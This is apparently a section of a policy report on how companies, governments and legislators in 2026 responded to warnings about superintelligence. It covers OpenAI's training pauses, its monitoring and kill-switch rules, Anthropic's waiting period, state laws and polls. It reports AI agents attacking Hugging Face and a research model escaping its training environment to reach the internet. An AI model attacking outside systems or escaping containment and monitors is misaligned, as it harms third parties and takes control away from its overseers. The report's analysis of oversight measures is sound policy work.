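ControlAI wants national bans on building superintelligence as a first step, but neither Britain nor the United States has passed one. Between July and December 2026, OpenAI twice paused some of its training, Anthropic adopted a short waiting period for new models, and President Donald Trump set up a task force. There is little basis for crediting Leahy with these measures, because his warning was one of many that summer and the Hugging Face attack gave companies and politicians other reasons to act.

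### Warnings from inside the companies

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day, according to Nolan (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A few days later, Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324.

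The signatories warn that AI's abilities may grow faster than people can understand or control them, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

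Leahy shares the signatories' fear about AI that builds AI, but he demands much more. They want the world to have a way to slow AI development but don't ask anyone to slow it yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they don't want a pause. The Decoder points out that they also disagree among themselves, which may be why the statement is so short. In comments Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company but said only that the world may need to slow AI "at some point in the future".

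Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a puzzle in game theory in which two prisoners each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. A company that slows down alone may lose to a less careful rival. This is a good argument for common rules, but it also gives every company an excuse not to slow down until someone else writes them.

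Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and said some people working on AI think it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. His posts soon had more than 100 million views.

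Two researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones. These are serious statements from people who work with unreleased models, although Hubinger's ten-year timeframe is much longer than Leahy's 18 months.

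Sceptics suspect that AI companies advertise the danger to make their products seem powerful. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before he would have received any of his shares, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. IBTimes UK called Leahy a "whistleblower". The label suits Coxon better, though he mostly disclosed what colleagues believed and how they talked in private. An article in Fortune (2026) criticised him for not explaining what anyone should do. In October he told a New York City Council hearing that the companies were being "extremely reckless", according to Digital Journal's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026).

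### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and said its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The company still released Astra 16 days later, as Axios reported.

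OpenAI used the time to make its test environments harder to escape and its agents easier to monitor. Software now inspects the internal activity of the company's more capable models while they work with tools in training and testing. Other AI systems investigate anything suspicious and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If an alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI's alert about Hugging Face came ten days after the attack began, so the new system would be a great improvement if it works. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

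The new measures didn't prevent another escape. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. Later that month it said it would no longer let such models use the internet during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

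In November OpenAI published fuller rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. Training stops automatically if monitors find that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Halting a job quickly is useful, but it depends on staff knowing that something needs to be stopped, and in July they didn't know.

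The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and the first covered only one type of training. They gave OpenAI time to contain its models better, but the company still plans to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a project Leahy would make a crime.

OpenAI has since gone further in its proposals for the whole industry. It said it would support international ways of deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". In a later post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going beyond each limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company has not said where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check.

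This looks similar to Leahy's position that superintelligence should stay illegal until scientists can control it, but the two differ on who decides. OpenAI is willing to begin with voluntary standards that the companies write together, which is what Leahy means when he complains of players refereeing their own match.

### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Amodei told CBS News that the speed of progress was a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). In November, he outlined a law for the most advanced models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit "embedded evaluators", independent inspectors with much the same access as employees. The law would also limit the speed at which AI could improve itself and give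 governments some control over the pace of development.

But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI will bring great benefits, particularly in medicine, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Leahy denies that companies can build superintelligence safely. If Leahy is right, the other two beliefs do little to justify continuing, because democracies couldn't use a superintelligence that nobody can control any more than dictatorships could.

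The speed limit is the part of the plan most relevant to Leahy's 2027 date. It would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a version for itself with a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait.

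If each model doubles the efficiency of AI software and is needed to build its successor, ten doublings could take as little as 20 weeks with the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted. They would take at least 20 to 30 months with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. Leahy's dates might require ten doublings within a year, so Amodei's wait would probably rule out that timetable, but Anthropic's would not.

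Even the longer wait might slow progress less than this suggests. One generation could bring several doublings, and companies could keep using older models to develop the next generation during the wait. If the rule applied only to "much stronger" models, a company might also avoid it by releasing a series of small improvements.

Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then. Staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The postponement came in the same month that Anthropic first sold shares to the public, when investors had reason to want the next model quickly.

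*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called them "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rich company can afford audits that might ruin a small one. But the waiting period would mostly restrict whichever company had the strongest model, and by independent rankings in November that was Anthropic.

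### Trump and Congress

Trump's statements on AI risk have gone back and forth. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). He now concedes that AI carries some risk, but he hasn't accepted that companies need strict laws.

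His administration has acted more forcefully than this suggests. Nolan reports that it had Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended for several weeks in the summer and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, with few published rules to explain either decision. Amodei writes that the White House has also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and has arranged a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The hotline falls far short of the mutual inspections Leahy wants, but the two governments would need a channel like it before they could agree on anything larger.

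Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill closest to Leahy's demand, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*).

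Several AI company employees endorsed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said that on the present course the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) still considered the bill unlikely to pass, because Congress had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

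The odds of federal AI legislation may improve a little in January, when Democrats take control of both houses (Parekh, 2026). McDaniel (2026) had already found lawmakers more willing to regulate, though not necessarily soon, in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. But Trump can veto any bill, as Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house. A federal ban by the end of 2027 therefore looks very unlikely, but a law on testing or disclosure is a realistic possibility.

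### State laws and the Manchester Compact

Three American states, including California and New York, have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developers covered.

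Illinois passed a similar law in July. The law makes Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of these developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028, just after the 18-month period in Leahy's warning ends.

Reporting deadlines only help once a company knows about an incident. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack two days after it began to investigate, which would have met either state's deadline, but by then the attack had been over for more than a week. An audit might have helped more, because an outsider could have asked why nobody was monitoring the tests properly.

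The lawmakers behind the three state laws seem to agree that their laws are not enough. In a letter of 4 September, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they asked the companies to slow development voluntarily, which no state had required, and said that coordinated efforts to do so were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in a speech on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office published the speech as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the group. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

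He describes the danger much as Leahy does, but his remedy is a set of principles. He indicated that the principles should come before any British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). ControlAI instead wants a British ban first and a treaty afterwards.

The main measures can be sorted by how much they would restrict a company.

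| Type of measure | Adopted | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Manchester Compact |
| Testing | Illinois audits from 2028; Anthropic's embedded evaluators; OpenAI's internal reviews | Amodei's compulsory tests and evaluators |
| Delay | OpenAI's two pauses, now over; Anthropic's 14-day wait | Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days; OpenAI's limits on superhuman AI |
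| Prohibition of superintelligence | None | Sanders and Casar's bill; ControlAI's British bill |

Companies have adopted their delays voluntarily, so they can end them at any time. The three state laws are binding, but a company could comply with all of them and still build a superintelligence if it published its plans, passed its audits and reported its accidents on time.

### What the polls asked

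Most Americans are uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% were "somewhat" or "very" concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026).

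The wording of the questions limits what campaigners can claim from these figures. AP-NORC asked about speed, and a person might want slower progress because of jobs, electricity bills or schoolwork without having thought about extinction. Quinnipiac did ask about survival, but its 73% includes people who are only somewhat concerned, and people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. Neither question was about a ban or a date. The polls suggest that a politician who proposed slowing AI would find a sympathetic audience, but they don't show that most voters want what Leahy wants or expect superintelligence by 2027.

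### ControlAI's lobbying record

The strongest evidence of ControlAI's influence is that an MP introduced the bill it drafted. The group's roughly 125 parliamentary supporters are also good evidence, because politicians who have signed a statement can be asked about it. But they make up less than a tenth of the two houses, and their signatures don't commit them to a ban.

The briefings happen in private, so the total of more than 400 lawmakers in four countries comes from ControlAI's own count. The American figure of more than 100 briefings includes meetings with staff and could include several with the same office, so it doesn't show how many of Congress's 535 voting members attended. ControlAI also reports that about half of the British lawmakers it briefed went on to support it. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably already more sympathetic than their colleagues,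 so the group can't expect to win over half of Parliament by briefing everyone.

Reports that Leahy has testified to Congress need stronger evidence than ControlAI's count of briefings, which are ordinary lobbying meetings. A witness testifies at a hearing before a named committee and usually leaves a written statement or a transcript. Without a committee and a date, it is safer to say that Leahy and his colleagues have briefed members of Congress and their staff.

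It is even harder to tell whether the briefings changed anyone's mind. Sanders wants the same kind of ban as ControlAI, but he first announced his plan on 3 September, six weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked a real company. By then, a senator could see without a lobbyist's help why AI might be hard to control.
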